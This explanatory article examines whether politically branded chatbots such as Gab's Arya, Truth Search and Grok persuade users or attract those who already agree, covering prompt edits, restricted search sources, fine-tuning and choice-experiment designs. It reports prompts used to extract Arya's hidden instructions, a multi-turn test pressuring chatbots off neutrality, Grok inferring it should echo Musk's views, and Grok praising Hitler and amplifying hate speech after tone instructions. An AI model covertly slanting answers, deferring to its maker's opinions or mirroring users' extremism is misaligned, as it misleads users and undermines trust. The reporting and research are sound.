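# Do Politically Branded AI Assistants Change Users' Beliefs or Attract People Who Already Agree?

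## Politically branded assistants and the three effects they could have

A politically branded AI assistant is a chatbot with a political outlook that its maker advertises or that is widely known. The best-known examples come from the American right: Arya, from the far-right social network Gab, Truth Search, from Donald Trump's network Truth Social, and, in part, Elon Musk's Grok. According to Blue Square Alliance, an advocacy group that monitors antisemitism, Gab launched its AI service in early 2024 to challenge what its creators call the "censorship" of mainstream AI tools.

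Critics on both sides worry that chatbots will pull users toward the politics of the people who make them. The opinion column *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* (Molloy, 2026) mocks US Vice President JD Vance for warning that AI makers will push their politics into every answer while apparently exempting Elon Musk from that warning. Whether a branded assistant changes anybody's politics is an empirical question. It might persuade its users, drive political camps further apart, or only attract people who already agree with it.

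A conservative who installs Arya might, a year later, strongly agree with statements he used to agree with mildly. Arya may have changed his views, or he may have installed it because he was already moving right. The news, arguments with relatives or an election campaign could also have influenced him during that year, and people's answers to the same question vary slightly from month to month anyway. To know Arya's effect, a researcher would have to know what he would have believed after a year without it, which nobody can observe. Studying a hundred users like him would not solve this problem, since all of them may have installed Arya because they were already moving right.

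### Who sets the outlook, and who knows about it

The operator is the company or group that builds a product on an AI model and decides how it behaves toward users. Some operators also trained the model, as with Grok, while others depend on another company's technology. Truth Search, for example, relies on the AI search company Perplexity, according to *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a test of seven chatbots by the Washington think tank Brookings.

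An operator's quickest tool is the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model before the user writes anything. These prompts generally set a chatbot's tone and purpose, according to Lawfare, and researchers tend to agree that they can meaningfully change what a model does. A political persona is a political outlook that an operator gives a chatbot through such instructions, selected sources or further training. Large developers allow their customers to do this to some extent. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists balanced treatment of controversial topics among the defaults that an operator can turn off, such as for a debate practice app. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can explicitly steer a model's point of view within safety limits, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model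 Spec* (2026).

An assistant is branded if the operator announces its political persona or people widely know about it, and it has an undisclosed slant if nobody has told the users. Users often have no way to check for one, and Anthropic asks Claude to assume that a user may be unable to see the operator's instructions. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

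A product can have both a political brand and an undisclosed slant. Musk had sold Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI well before 2025, when it began to bring up the supposed "white genocide". Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that Grok's maker essentially confirmed that someone had changed the system prompt to make it take the narrative seriously. Users who picked Grok for its reputation had not agreed to that instruction. In other cases, outsiders see a chatbot's behaviour change and can only guess why. The US government launched a chatbot on America.gov on September 29, 2026, which at first contradicted Trump's false claim that he won the 2020 election but within days stopped answering certain political questions. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) describes speculation, but no proof, that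 the administration had interfered.

If an assistant's political slant is not disclosed, it can still persuade users, perhaps more easily than if they knew about it. But the slant can hardly attract people until they have noticed it or heard about it.

### Three effects in the same 100 people

Persuasion happens when a source changes someone's views in the direction it argues for. Polarisation happens when opposed groups move further apart, either in their views (attitude polarisation) or in their feelings toward each other (affective polarisation). Sorting happens when different political groups come to use different sources, whether or not anyone's views change. Persuasion is by definition caused by the source, but a chatbot may or may not be the cause of polarisation or sorting.

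In a hypothetical study, a researcher follows 50 liberals and 50 conservatives and scores their views from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). At the start, they all use the same general assistant. Then a liberal assistant and a conservative assistant come on the market, and the researcher scores their views again a year later.

| What happened in the year | Who uses what at the end | Liberals' average | Conservatives' average | Gap |
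| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet (the start) | All 100 use the general assistant | 3.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Persuasion alone | All 100 use the conservative assistant | 3.5 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Polarisation alone | All 100 still use the general assistant; a bitter election divided them | 2.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Sorting alone | 45 in each group use the assistant that matches their politics, 5 use the other | 3.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
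| All three | As in sorting, and each assistant moves its users half a point its way | 2.6 | 7.4 | 4.8 |

Under persuasion alone, everyone moves right by half a point and the gap stays the same, so a researcher who tracked only the gap would miss the shift. Under sorting alone, no individual changes, but at the end of the year users of the conservative assistant average 6.6 and users of the liberal one average 3.4. A researcher with no earlier survey for comparison could easily attribute that 3.2-point difference to the assistants.

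When all three happen together, each assistant has persuaded every one of its users, but the average of the 100 people is still exactly 5, because the two pushes cancel out. The gap has grown all the same. Nobody had to recoil from an opposing argument for that to happen; ordinary persuasion was enough once most people were listening to their own side. (None of these scores would pick up affective polarisation. For that the researcher would have to ask a separate question, such as how warmly people feel toward the other party.)

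Real data can also mix the effects. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, built a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot to fact-check political headlines. In one experiment, 293 Americans chose a bot after seeing examples of the news outlets it drew on. The left-leaning bot was chosen by 88.8% of liberals and the right-leaning one by 64.2% of conservatives, which is sorting. In the other, 412 people had to use both bots in turn. Their trust in a true headline rose by 0.93 points on a five-point scale when a bot correctly labeled it true, and fell by 0.96 when a bot wrongly labeled it false. People largely followed the verdict even when the bot's politics conflicted with their own. This is a narrow kind of persuasion, because trusting a headline about politics is not the same as holding a political attitude.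 The session also took only about twenty minutes.

Before-and-after figures can also hide an effect. Suppose that without a branded assistant the 50 conservatives would have drifted from 7 to 6.6 over the year, as some lost interest and others heard good arguments from the other side. With the conservative assistant they stay at 7. The assistant has not converted anyone, but it has kept their scores 0.4 points higher than they would have been. So the man who installed Arya could have firmer views for reasons unrelated to it, and Arya could be a large part of why his neighbour's views have not changed.

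Election researchers studied this problem long before chatbots, along with selective exposure, the tendency to choose sources that fit one's existing views. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues at Columbia University studied the 1940 presidential campaign in Erie County, Ohio. Their book treats activation (a campaign brings out a dormant preference), reinforcement (it keeps decided voters where they are) and conversion (it makes them switch) as separate effects, and Lazarsfeld's chapter *The Reinforcement Effect* is about keeping existing supporters. According to a summary on Wikisum, an archive of anonymous reading notes, his later book with Bernard Berelson and William McPhee, *Voting* (1954), similarly found that the mass media reinforced what voters were already disposed to think and did not change it. In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance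 offered a motive for selective exposure. Holding conflicting beliefs, or acting against one's beliefs, is uncomfortable, so people look for information that eases the conflict and avoid information that would sharpen it. His example was a smoker who eagerly reads criticism of the research on smoking and skips articles that praise it. A conservative who finds mainstream chatbots irritatingly liberal has a similar reason to install Arya, even before reading any of its answers.

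Studies use scales of different lengths, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely answers vary between people. For example, the standard deviation of adult men's height is roughly 7.5 centimetres, so about two-thirds of men are within 7.5 centimetres of the average. Insoles that add 1.5 centimetres therefore have an effect of 0.2 SD, enough to move a man of average height from taller than 50% of men to taller than about 58%. If views on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2.5, a shift of half a point is also 0.2 SD. The effect is an average, so everyone may have moved slightly, or a few people may have moved a long way.

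### From persona to belief

Arya could have made the man's views firmer only if four things happened in order: Gab built the persona, the man chose the assistant, he encountered the persona in conversation, and he accepted what he read.

A politically branded assistant may not have the politics its brand suggests. On the political quizzes that Brookings used, Arya scored furthest right of the seven chatbots, but Truth Search scored left of centre even though it cited conservative outlets. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a test for The Washington Post, Schaul (2026) found that even models with conservative marketing cited left-leaning arguments more often on average. A brand is therefore weak evidence of an assistant's persona, and the product itself has to be tested.

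People also have to choose to use a politically branded assistant before it can influence them. In 2025 an analysis by the Antisemitism Research Center in The Jerusalem Post described Gab AI as a fringe tool, though Gab's founder, Andrew Torba, claimed that its popularity was rising. Someone who installs Gab's assistant, Arya, may still use it mostly for recipes and spreadsheets, because chatbot users, unlike viewers of a partisan television channel, usually choose the subject. Speaking about AI persuasion in general, the political scientist Adam Berinsky accepts that AI can shift attitudes in a controlled conversation more than traditional advertisements do, but says that the step from there to deciding an election "still has to clear the delivery problem — and nobody has" (quoted in MIT Political Science's *Adam Berinsky quoted in editorial by Thomas B. Edsall about the upheaval*).

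Most chatbot experiments test acceptance, because the researchers handle the earlier steps by building the bot, assigning people to it and setting the topic. Scientific American describes three such studies in the UK in which nearly 77,000 participants discussed political issues with chatbots. These experiments can measure how much people's views change once a political conversation is under way, but not how many people would have started one.

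That matters because the steps multiply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2% of adults choose a branded assistant, half of those ever discuss politics with it, and those discussions shift their views by 0.2 SD. The average shift across all adults is then 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.002 SD, a hundredth of the shift among those who discussed politics with it. This calculation assumes that people who choose the assistant respond as randomly assigned people would. Selective exposure is a reason to doubt that, because people who seek out a conservative chatbot may have little room left to move right, or may be unusually ready to believe it.

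## How an operator gives a chatbot a political outlook

Most large models lean left on political questions, so an operator that wants a conservative chatbot usually has to counteract the lean of the model it starts with. Musk blames the text that models learn from. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces a July 2025 post in which he complained of a "vast mountain" of left-wing rubbish on the internet and a much smaller right-wing one. Brookings also points to the training data, much of which comes from Wikipedia and from Reddit, whose users lean left. To change a model's lean, an operator can write instructions, limit what the chatbot may search, or train the model further.

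### Instructions in the system prompt

A language model writes a reply by continuing the text in front of it, and that text begins with the system prompt, which the operator writes. An operator can edit a few sentences of the prompt in an afternoon and change the chatbot's politics for every user at once, without changing the model itself. But the operator does not control how the model will apply those sentences to a question nobody anticipated.

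Gab wrote political beliefs into Arya's instructions. In 2024, prompts designed to expose those instructions produced a list that included "You believe the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated" and "You are against vaccines", according to Gilbert in *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust*. Chatbots sometimes garble or invent their own instructions, so a list like this is good evidence but not proof. Users can see a chatbot's instructions only if the operator publishes them or somebody extracts them.

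The best-documented political edits are to Grok, a chatbot from Musk's company xAI that answers questions publicly on his social network X. In February 2025, X users discovered that a new instruction had briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, according to Platformer.

The "white genocide" replies followed on May 14. For several hours Grok brought up the supposed genocide of white South Africans in conversations about other things. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s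 xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI added that the person had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. The company never named the person. The baseball reply shows a weakness of the method, because the same prompt precedes every conversation and an instruction about one subject can affect replies about all the others.

In June, Grok wrote that violence from right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. According to PolitiFact, xAI told Grok over the July 4 weekend to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". By July 8, users were complaining that Grok was tilting to the right again (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward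 tilt*). The same day, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI apologised, but it blamed other lines in the instructions. It ran ablations, which means removing pieces one at a time to see when the bad behaviour stops, and settled on three lines that Willison (2025) reproduces. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others had it match the tone of the post it was answering and reply "just like a human". By xAI's account, these lines led Grok to put an engaging reply ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever leanings a user had already shown, including any hate speech in the thread. The apology, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* covers, called the lines "deprecated code".

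If that explanation is right, a few lines about tone were enough to make Grok praise Hitler once it had extremist posts to imitate, and nobody at xAI had to ask for it. But the explanation is also convenient, since it implies that the political instructions added after Musk's complaints were not to blame, and outsiders cannot check it. After the May episode, xAI had promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to IT-Online. Willison looked there for the line about not being afraid to offend and found that it had never appeared in the published history. So even users who read the public prompt could not have known about an instruction that xAI considered a cause of Grok's behavior.

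The New York Times measured the less dramatic effects of these edits, using a method described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. They used the developer interface and attached system prompts xAI had used on different dates to recreate the chatbot's older behaviour. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" under the May 16 prompt but named the left under the July 6 prompt.

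By July 11, Grok's answers had moved right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy, but they still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. The Times also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version xAI sells to businesses without the editorial instructions, and got much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This is fairly direct evidence that instructions alone can shift a chatbot's politics, and that they shift its answers much more on some subjects than on others. "It's not that easy to control," the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told the Times, as quoted in eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers*. He noted that Grok still criticised Musk every day.

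### Limits on what the chatbot may search

Many chatbots search the web before they answer. The software fetches a few pages, and the model uses them to write its reply. An operator can restrict the search to outlets it approves of without changing the model.

Truth Social appears to have done this with Truth Search, which runs on the search engine Perplexity. When Truth Search launched in August 2025, Axios asked it and the public version of Perplexity seven questions, including what happened on January 6, 2021, whether Trump lost the 2020 election, and whether the new *Naked Gun* film was any good. Axios reported in *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025) that Fox News was the most common or only source in all seven Truth Search answers. Public Perplexity cited Wikipedia, Reddit, NPR and Politico, among others. The two products shared no sources,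 but most of their answers were similar.

Perplexity told Axios that it lets customers choose their sources and that Truth Social would have set any limits. Truth Social had not mentioned limits in its announcement. A user who sees that nearly all the links under an answer lead to Fox will conclude that the operator restricted the sources, but cannot tell from the links which outlets it left out.

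Brookings tested how much the sources affect the answers. In 2025 its researchers gave seven chatbots two quizzes designed for people. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements to agree or disagree with and produces one economic and one social score. The Political Typology Quiz, from the polling organisation Pew, has 16 questions and places people on a line from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". The researchers asked each question in a new chat, collected three answers and scored the most frequent one. If a chatbot refused, they pressed it up to five times to choose an option.

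Truth Search cited only a few conservative outlets, but it landed on the liberal side of both Political Compass scales, and Pew's quiz classed it as "outsider left". Many of the articles it cited had little to do with the question. Under a question about public funding for broadcasters, for instance, it listed pieces on Trump at the United Nations and on the Chinese Communist Party. With sources like these, the answer has to come mostly from the model, and Truth Social had left the model's own leanings in place. (A quiz about values is a hard test for this method, though. Approved sources probably matter more when somebody asks what happened in Washington yesterday, because the model then has to rely on what it finds.)

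A chatbot can also come to rely on a narrow set of sources that no operator has listed. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 was searching X for Musk's opinions before it answered controversial questions. xAI said that a question such as "What do you think?" led the model to infer that it should agree with its maker or with Musk (The Decoder, *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, 2025). The company changed the system prompt to stop the searches.

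### Further training on chosen examples

Further training, usually called fine-tuning, changes the model itself. The operator collects questions and the kind of answers it wants, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make similar answers more likely. The model can then express the outlook without being instructed to, including on questions that were not among the examples. The operator cannot be sure what the model will generalise from the examples.

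Fine-tuning a model toward a political outlook does not take a large company. The researcher David Rozado, who has done it, reported that it was relatively straightforward, and Mind Matters (2024) quotes him as describing it as "requiring only modest [computing] and a low volume of customized training data". Gab already had plenty of suitable text, and according to Blue Square Alliance, the model behind its early chatbot characters, one of which was Adolf Hitler, was trained on posts from the site. Fine-tuning is the hardest of the methods for users to detect because there is no prompt to extract and there are no links to inspect. Nobody can identify a political opinion by reading the model's weights, so users can only ask questions and examine the answers.

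Brookings tested the political leanings of Gab's chatbot Arya and concluded that Gab's fine-tuning had worked. Arya scored as the most conservative of the seven chatbots on both Political Compass scales and fell into Pew's furthest-right category. When asked to rate the parties from 0 to 100, it gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70, while nearly every other chatbot gave both parties 50 or refused to answer.

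Arya also gave inconsistent answers to 34 of the 80 questions (42.5%) when each was asked three times, occasionally giving three different ones. It often scrambled the wording as well, turning "Strongly agree" into "agreeStrongly". The overall score doesn't show this inconsistency because it uses the most common answer to each question. Two people who ask Arya the same thing on the same day may well get answers with different politics. Clumsy fine-tuning could cause this, but Gab has also put political beliefs in Arya's prompt, so an outsider cannot tell how much of its behaviour comes from training.

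Grok's results raise the same difficulty. On the Political Compass Test, it had moved clearly to the right since Rozado gave chatbots the same quiz in 2024, while the other mainstream chatbots had barely moved. On Pew's quiz, its result was "establishment liberal". Brookings thinks fine-tuning is the most likely cause of the shift and cites an exchange from July 2025. When Grok's answer to a question about the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation, Musk called it idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version answered low birth rates. But a prompt edit would explain an overnight change to one answer at least as well, and the Times had produced a rightward shift by switching prompts. Fine-tuning and prompt edits could both have contributed, since xAI had also released new models since 2024.

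### How the answers look to people who cannot see the brand

Political quizzes force a chatbot to pick an option, which users rarely do. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall instead showed Americans chatbots' ordinary answers to political questions and asked whether they seemed slanted, and in which direction. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, the raters did not know which model had written an answer, so they could not rate Grok as conservative just because Musk owns it.

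*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes the first round, in which more than 10,000 people judged 24 models on 30 questions. They saw nearly every model as left-leaning on 18 of the questions. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's came second. In the next round, in late summer 2025, xAI's Grok was "deemed the most left-wing" of the major models tested, according to *AI’s Political Architecture* (Hall, 2025). Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, but even Democrats saw it in three of the five models.

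A few weeks after xAI's instructions had pushed Grok to the right, Americans who did not know they were reading Grok rated it the most left-wing model. Both findings can be true, because the Times measured how Grok's answers changed, and a chatbot can move right on half its answers and still be on the left. The two tests also used different questions and possibly different versions of Grok, since Grok on X carried instructions that the business version did not. Hall accepts that contested political questions have no objectively unbiased answer, so the ratings have no neutral baseline. They can rank the models by perceived slant but not measure how far any of them is from the truth.

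### Grok and Arya in 2026

xAI has kept the brand. A spokesperson told Fox News in 2026 that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence". In May, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, published the result most favourable to that description. They had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 divisive issues, again without knowing the model, and converted approval to a scale from 0 to 1. Grok 4.1 averaged 0.60 among people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.61 among those on the liberal side. GPT 5.4 scored 0.60 and 0.72, and the default answers of Claude, Gemini and Llama leaned liberal as well.

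Grok's average was even because liberals preferred its answers on some issues, such as abortion and universal basic income, and conservatives preferred them on others, such as deportation and taxing the wealthy. Its answers were not especially popular with either side. On 19 of the 20 issues, another answer in the study pleased one side more without pleasing the other any less.

In June, Schaul tested six models for The Washington Post by asking them political questions and sorting the answers by whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The figures appear in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The company Vetto instead had another AI model play the user in conversations of 26 to 30 messages, designed to draw the chatbot away from neutrality. A panel of four models then judged whether the chatbot had stayed neutral.

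| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments (The Washington Post) | Conversations that passed as neutral on one attempt (Vetto) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | not in the test |
| Arya | 50% | not in the test |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 30% |

Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers in the Post's test but came last of the five models Vetto tested. Both results could be right, because a chatbot that handles a single question evenly may still give way after twenty messages of pressure. But Vetto used AI models as judges, and they may have political biases, so its ranking deserves less weight than ratings from thousands of people.

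Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the Post's test, but it still gave left-leaning ones more often. On transgender rights it offered only right-leaning arguments, matching Musk's public position, and The Decoder suspects that someone had intervened on that subject. More surprisingly, Arya gave left-leaning arguments about twelve times as often as right-leaning ones in the Post's test, even though Gab advertises it as "built with Christian values and conservative principles" and it had been the most conservative of the seven chatbots in the Brookings test. Gab may have changed the model between the two tests, or Arya may pick conservative options on a quiz but rely on what the underlying model learned when it has to argue in its own words. The published results do not establish which. The Decoder also objects to how the test classified answers, because the right-leaning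 position on some topics conflicts with scientific consensus, so an accurate answer would count as left-leaning.

Research on persuasion has to distinguish a chatbot's brand, its instructions and its output. A survey of Grok users identifies people who chose a brand, but some of them have been reading liberal arguments about abortion. An experiment that labels a chatbot "conservative" tests how people react to the label. Researchers who instruct a chatbot to argue for the right still have to read the transcripts to find out whether it did.

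## How researchers separate persuasion from self-selection

*Persuading the Enemy*, by de Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues, begins by quoting Barack Obama's remark in January 2018 that Fox News viewers were "living on a different planet" from listeners to National Public Radio. The two audiences may have been that far apart, but self-selection makes it hard to tell how much the channels contributed. As with Arya's users, people who already disagreed about politics had also picked different channels.

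Researchers can reduce self-selection bias by comparing users and non-users of the same age, education and party, but they can only adjust for what they have measured. Two 55-year-old Republicans with the same degree may differ in how much they resent the mainstream media, and the more resentful one is more likely to install Arya. If researchers haven't measured resentment, its effect on users' views will look like an effect of Arya.

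### What forced exposure measures

A forced-exposure experiment randomly assigns people to a source, so they cannot choose or avoid it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a difference at the end comes from either the source or chance, and chance differences shrink as the groups grow. This design removes self-selection, and its result is an average over everyone in the study, including people who would never have opened the source on their own.

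The psychologist Carl Hovland wrote in 1959 that an experiment's audience is "fully exposed to the communication", while a natural audience is limited to the people who expose themselves to it. Leeper (2016), in *How does treatment self-selection affect inferences about political communication?*, quotes him and adds that an experiment might correctly find that a message works on average even though it works only on people who would never choose to see it, so a campaign that relied on that average would waste its money.

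If the source affects everyone equally, the average effect is enough, but researchers can't tell from the average alone whether the effect is equal.

### Adding a group that can choose

Gaines and Kuklinski (2011), in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self‐Selection*, proposed adding some self-selection to random assignment. The idea came from medicine, where some patients care strongly about which treatment they get. Srinivasan (2025), in *When Audiences Can Tune Out*, traces it to a 1989 paper on clinical trials and credits Gaines and Kuklinski, who studied attack ads, with bringing it into political communication research.

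One kind of choice experiment randomly assigns people to three groups. The first has to use the source being studied, the second has to use something else (the control), and the third may choose between the two. The political scientists Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson applied this design to cable television. According to an account published by the Cultural Cognition Project, a research group at Yale, people in the choice group got a remote control and could watch all of a show, none of it, or flip back and forth as they would at home.

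Choosers are the people who would pick the source, and p is their share of the choice group. Because people were assigned to groups at random, choosers make up about the same share of the other two groups, although nobody can tell which individuals they are.

Now compare the choice group with the control group. Non-choosers saw the control material in both, so they add nothing to the difference. Choosers saw the source in one group and the control material in the other. The whole difference between the two averages must come from them, and because they are only a fraction p of the group, it equals p times the effect on each chooser. Dividing by p gives that effect:

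effect on choosers = (choice mean − control mean) / p

The comparison between the assigned group and the choice group works the other way round. Choosers saw the source in both, so they cancel out. Non-choosers saw it only in the assigned group, and they make up 1 − p of the people:

effect on non-choosers = (assigned mean − choice mean) / (1 − p)

Adding the two effects, weighted by p and 1 − p, cancels the choice mean and leaves the assigned mean minus the control mean, which is the result of an ordinary forced-exposure experiment.

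### An invented example

Suppose a study measures support for a policy from 0 to 100. Support averages 50 in a control group that uses a neutral chatbot, 56 in a group assigned a conservative chatbot, and 51 in a group that can choose between them, where a quarter of the people pick the conservative one. (These numbers are made up.) The conservative chatbot's effect is (51 − 50) / 0.25, or 4 points, among people who would choose it, and (56 − 51) / 0.75, or about 6.7 points, among those who wouldn't.

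In the choice group, the people who picked the conservative chatbot average 74 and the rest average 43.3. With those two figures the researcher can work out what the average must have been for each kind of person in every group:

| Group | Choosers (25%) | Non-choosers (75%) | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 70 | 43.3 | 50 |
| Assigned | 74 | 50 | 56 |
| Choice | 74 | 43.3 | 51 |

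A survey of users and non-users would find 74 for users and 43.3 for non-users, a gap of 30.7 points. The control row shows that these two kinds of people would differ by 26.7 points even if none of them had used the conservative chatbot. Self-selection therefore accounts for 87% of the gap, and the chatbot accounts for the remaining 4 points.

The same table supports three defensible estimates of the chatbot's effect. Requiring everyone to use it would raise average support by 6 points. Among people who choose to use it, support rises by 4 points. Offering it as an option raises average support by 1 point, because three-quarters of people ignore it. A headline reporting 6 points would describe the experiment accurately, but the 1-point estimate is a better guide to what would happen in the country.

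Dividing by p magnifies random error along with the effect. A researcher who wants an even chance of detecting an average effect of 0.2 SD needs about 200 people per group in a forced-exposure experiment. To detect an effect of that size on choosers with the formula above, she needs about 3,200 per group if a quarter of people choose the source, and about 500,000 if only 2% do. The three-group design is therefore nearly useless for a fringe product such as Arya unless the researcher first finds people who might want it.

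Leeper's own experiment shows how quickly the estimates become uncertain, even when most people choose the same option. In 2011 he had Americans read an article either for or against a rule that would make electricity companies buy renewable energy. He assigned the article to some participants and let the others choose between two headlines. Of those given a choice, 69% picked the favourable article. On a scale from 0 to 1, reading the favourable article instead of the critical one raised support for the rule by 0.08 on average. The estimate was 0.12 for people inclined to pick the favourable article and 0.01 for people inclined to pick the critical one.

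Leeper's conclusion that the article moved only the first kind of reader seems too strong. The margin of error on the 0.01 runs from roughly −0.19 to 0.21, so the second kind may have moved as much as the first, or more. And when he measured how far each person had shifted from an answer given the previous summer, the two effects were nearly equal, at 0.12 and 0.09.

### Asking for preferences first

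The two formulas work only when there are exactly two options. Suppose people can choose between a liberal chatbot, a conservative one and a neutral one. A quarter pick the liberal chatbot, a quarter pick the conservative one, and each of these moves its users 4 points in its own direction. The two shifts cancel, so the choice group's average is the same as the control group's, and researchers can't work out two unknown effects from the one difference between the groups. According to de Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues, Arceneaux and his colleagues ran into this limit because they offered liberal, conservative and entertainment programmes and then had to analyse the choice group as a whole.

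De Benedictis-Kessner, Matthew Baum, Adam Berinsky and Teppei Yamamoto addressed self-selection with the Preference-Incorporating Choice and Assignment design, or PICA, which asks all participants for a preference before assigning them to groups. Their 7,298 American participants first said whether they would choose an article from Fox News, MSNBC or the Food Network. They then answered demographic questions and did some distracting tasks, a "washout" period meant to keep them from repeating their first answer just to be consistent. The researchers then randomly assigned half of them to a forced group, which read an article from a randomly selected outlet, and let the other half choose. The Fox and MSNBC articles were nearly identical, except that Fox's included passages against legalising marijuana and MSNBC's included passages for it. At the end, all participants answered ten questions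 about the drug.

Because the researchers had recorded preferences, they could compare people in the forced group who had named Fox and got the Fox article with those who had named Fox but got the MSNBC article. Self-selection cannot explain a difference between them, since they had all made the same choice. The researchers could make the same comparison among people who had named MSNBC and among people who preferred to read about groceries. In the choice group, Fox readers ended up 0.72 SD more conservative on marijuana than MSNBC readers. That gap was about four times the largest shift the articles caused in any of the three audiences.

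Asking people which assistant they would pick before assigning them one also makes small audiences practical to study. If 2% of adults would pick Arya, a researcher has to ask about 20,000 to find 400 who say they would. She can then assign half of the 400 to Arya and half to something else, and compare the two groups directly instead of dividing an average effect across all adults by 0.02.

### Stated and revealed preferences

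PICA's comparisons rely on stated preferences (what people say they would choose) rather than revealed preferences (what they actually choose), so they are only as accurate as people's answers. If some people who name Fox would actually have read MSNBC, the "Fox" group is a mixture of the two audiences. Even random mistakes make the audiences look more alike than they are, which hides differences in how they respond.

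Members of the choice group first state a preference and then make a choice, so researchers can check whether the two match. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues use the mismatches to work out how wrong their estimates could be. They start from the worst case, in which people who chose against their stated preference could hold any opinion, and calculate the smallest and largest effects that would fit the data. Then they limit how much these switchers may differ from the rest, for example to a tenth of the scale, and recalculate the range. If the range excludes zero even under a loose limit, the finding is fairly safe.

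But this check compares one survey answer with another given a few minutes later. Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues, in *Media Measurement Matters*, compared survey answers with real behaviour. In February 2018 they repeated the Fox, MSNBC and Food Network experiment with articles on education policy. The participants belonged to a comScore panel, and 3,383 of them let the company's software record their web browsing. The researchers averaged the political slant of the news sites each person had visited in the previous month, rating each site by the politics of the Facebook users who shared its links.

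In the survey, the great majority of people picked the outlet they had said they preferred. Their browsing matched their survey answers much less closely. Only 64% of people with the most conservative news diets said they preferred Fox, and 66% of those with the most liberal diets said they preferred MSNBC. The news visits of people who preferred Fox overlapped by nearly two-thirds with those of people who preferred MSNBC.

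The researchers' conclusions depended on how they measured people's media preferences. When they sorted people by stated preference, those who liked one side's outlet still seemed open to persuasion by the other side's. When they sorted people by browsing history, those with the most partisan diets barely changed their views, and the changes that did occur came mostly from outlets on their own side. Browsing records are incomplete because they leave out television, and they can mislead because someone may visit Fox's website to read about football. But researchers can use them to see where people's habits differ from their survey answers. Wittenberg and colleagues suspect that some people name a channel to express their political identity. A conservative might likewise tell a pollster that he would prefer a conservative chatbot but keep using ChatGPT every day.

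### What the designs take for granted

The formulas assume that people respond to a source, or to the control material, in the same way whether they chose it or a researcher assigned it. This assumption could plausibly fail. Someone assigned to use Arya may argue with it out of annoyance, and someone who wanted Arya but got a neutral chatbot may participate grudgingly.

Even small violations of this assumption can distort the estimates a lot. In the invented example, the effect on choosers is calculated from a 1-point difference between the choice group and the control group. If people who get no choice are a little irritated and give answers 1 point lower as a result, the real effect on choosers is zero, and the effect on non-choosers is 8 points instead of 6.7. The ordinary forced-exposure result is still 6 points, because the irritation lowers both groups' answers equally. The choice design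 therefore provides more useful information than forced exposure, but it needs an assumption that forced exposure can sometimes do without.

The formulas also assume that the three groups contain the same share of choosers. Random assignment ensures this at the start, but Srinivasan notes that people who strongly dislike a source may quit when they are assigned to it. The assigned group then looks more persuadable than it would if they had stayed.

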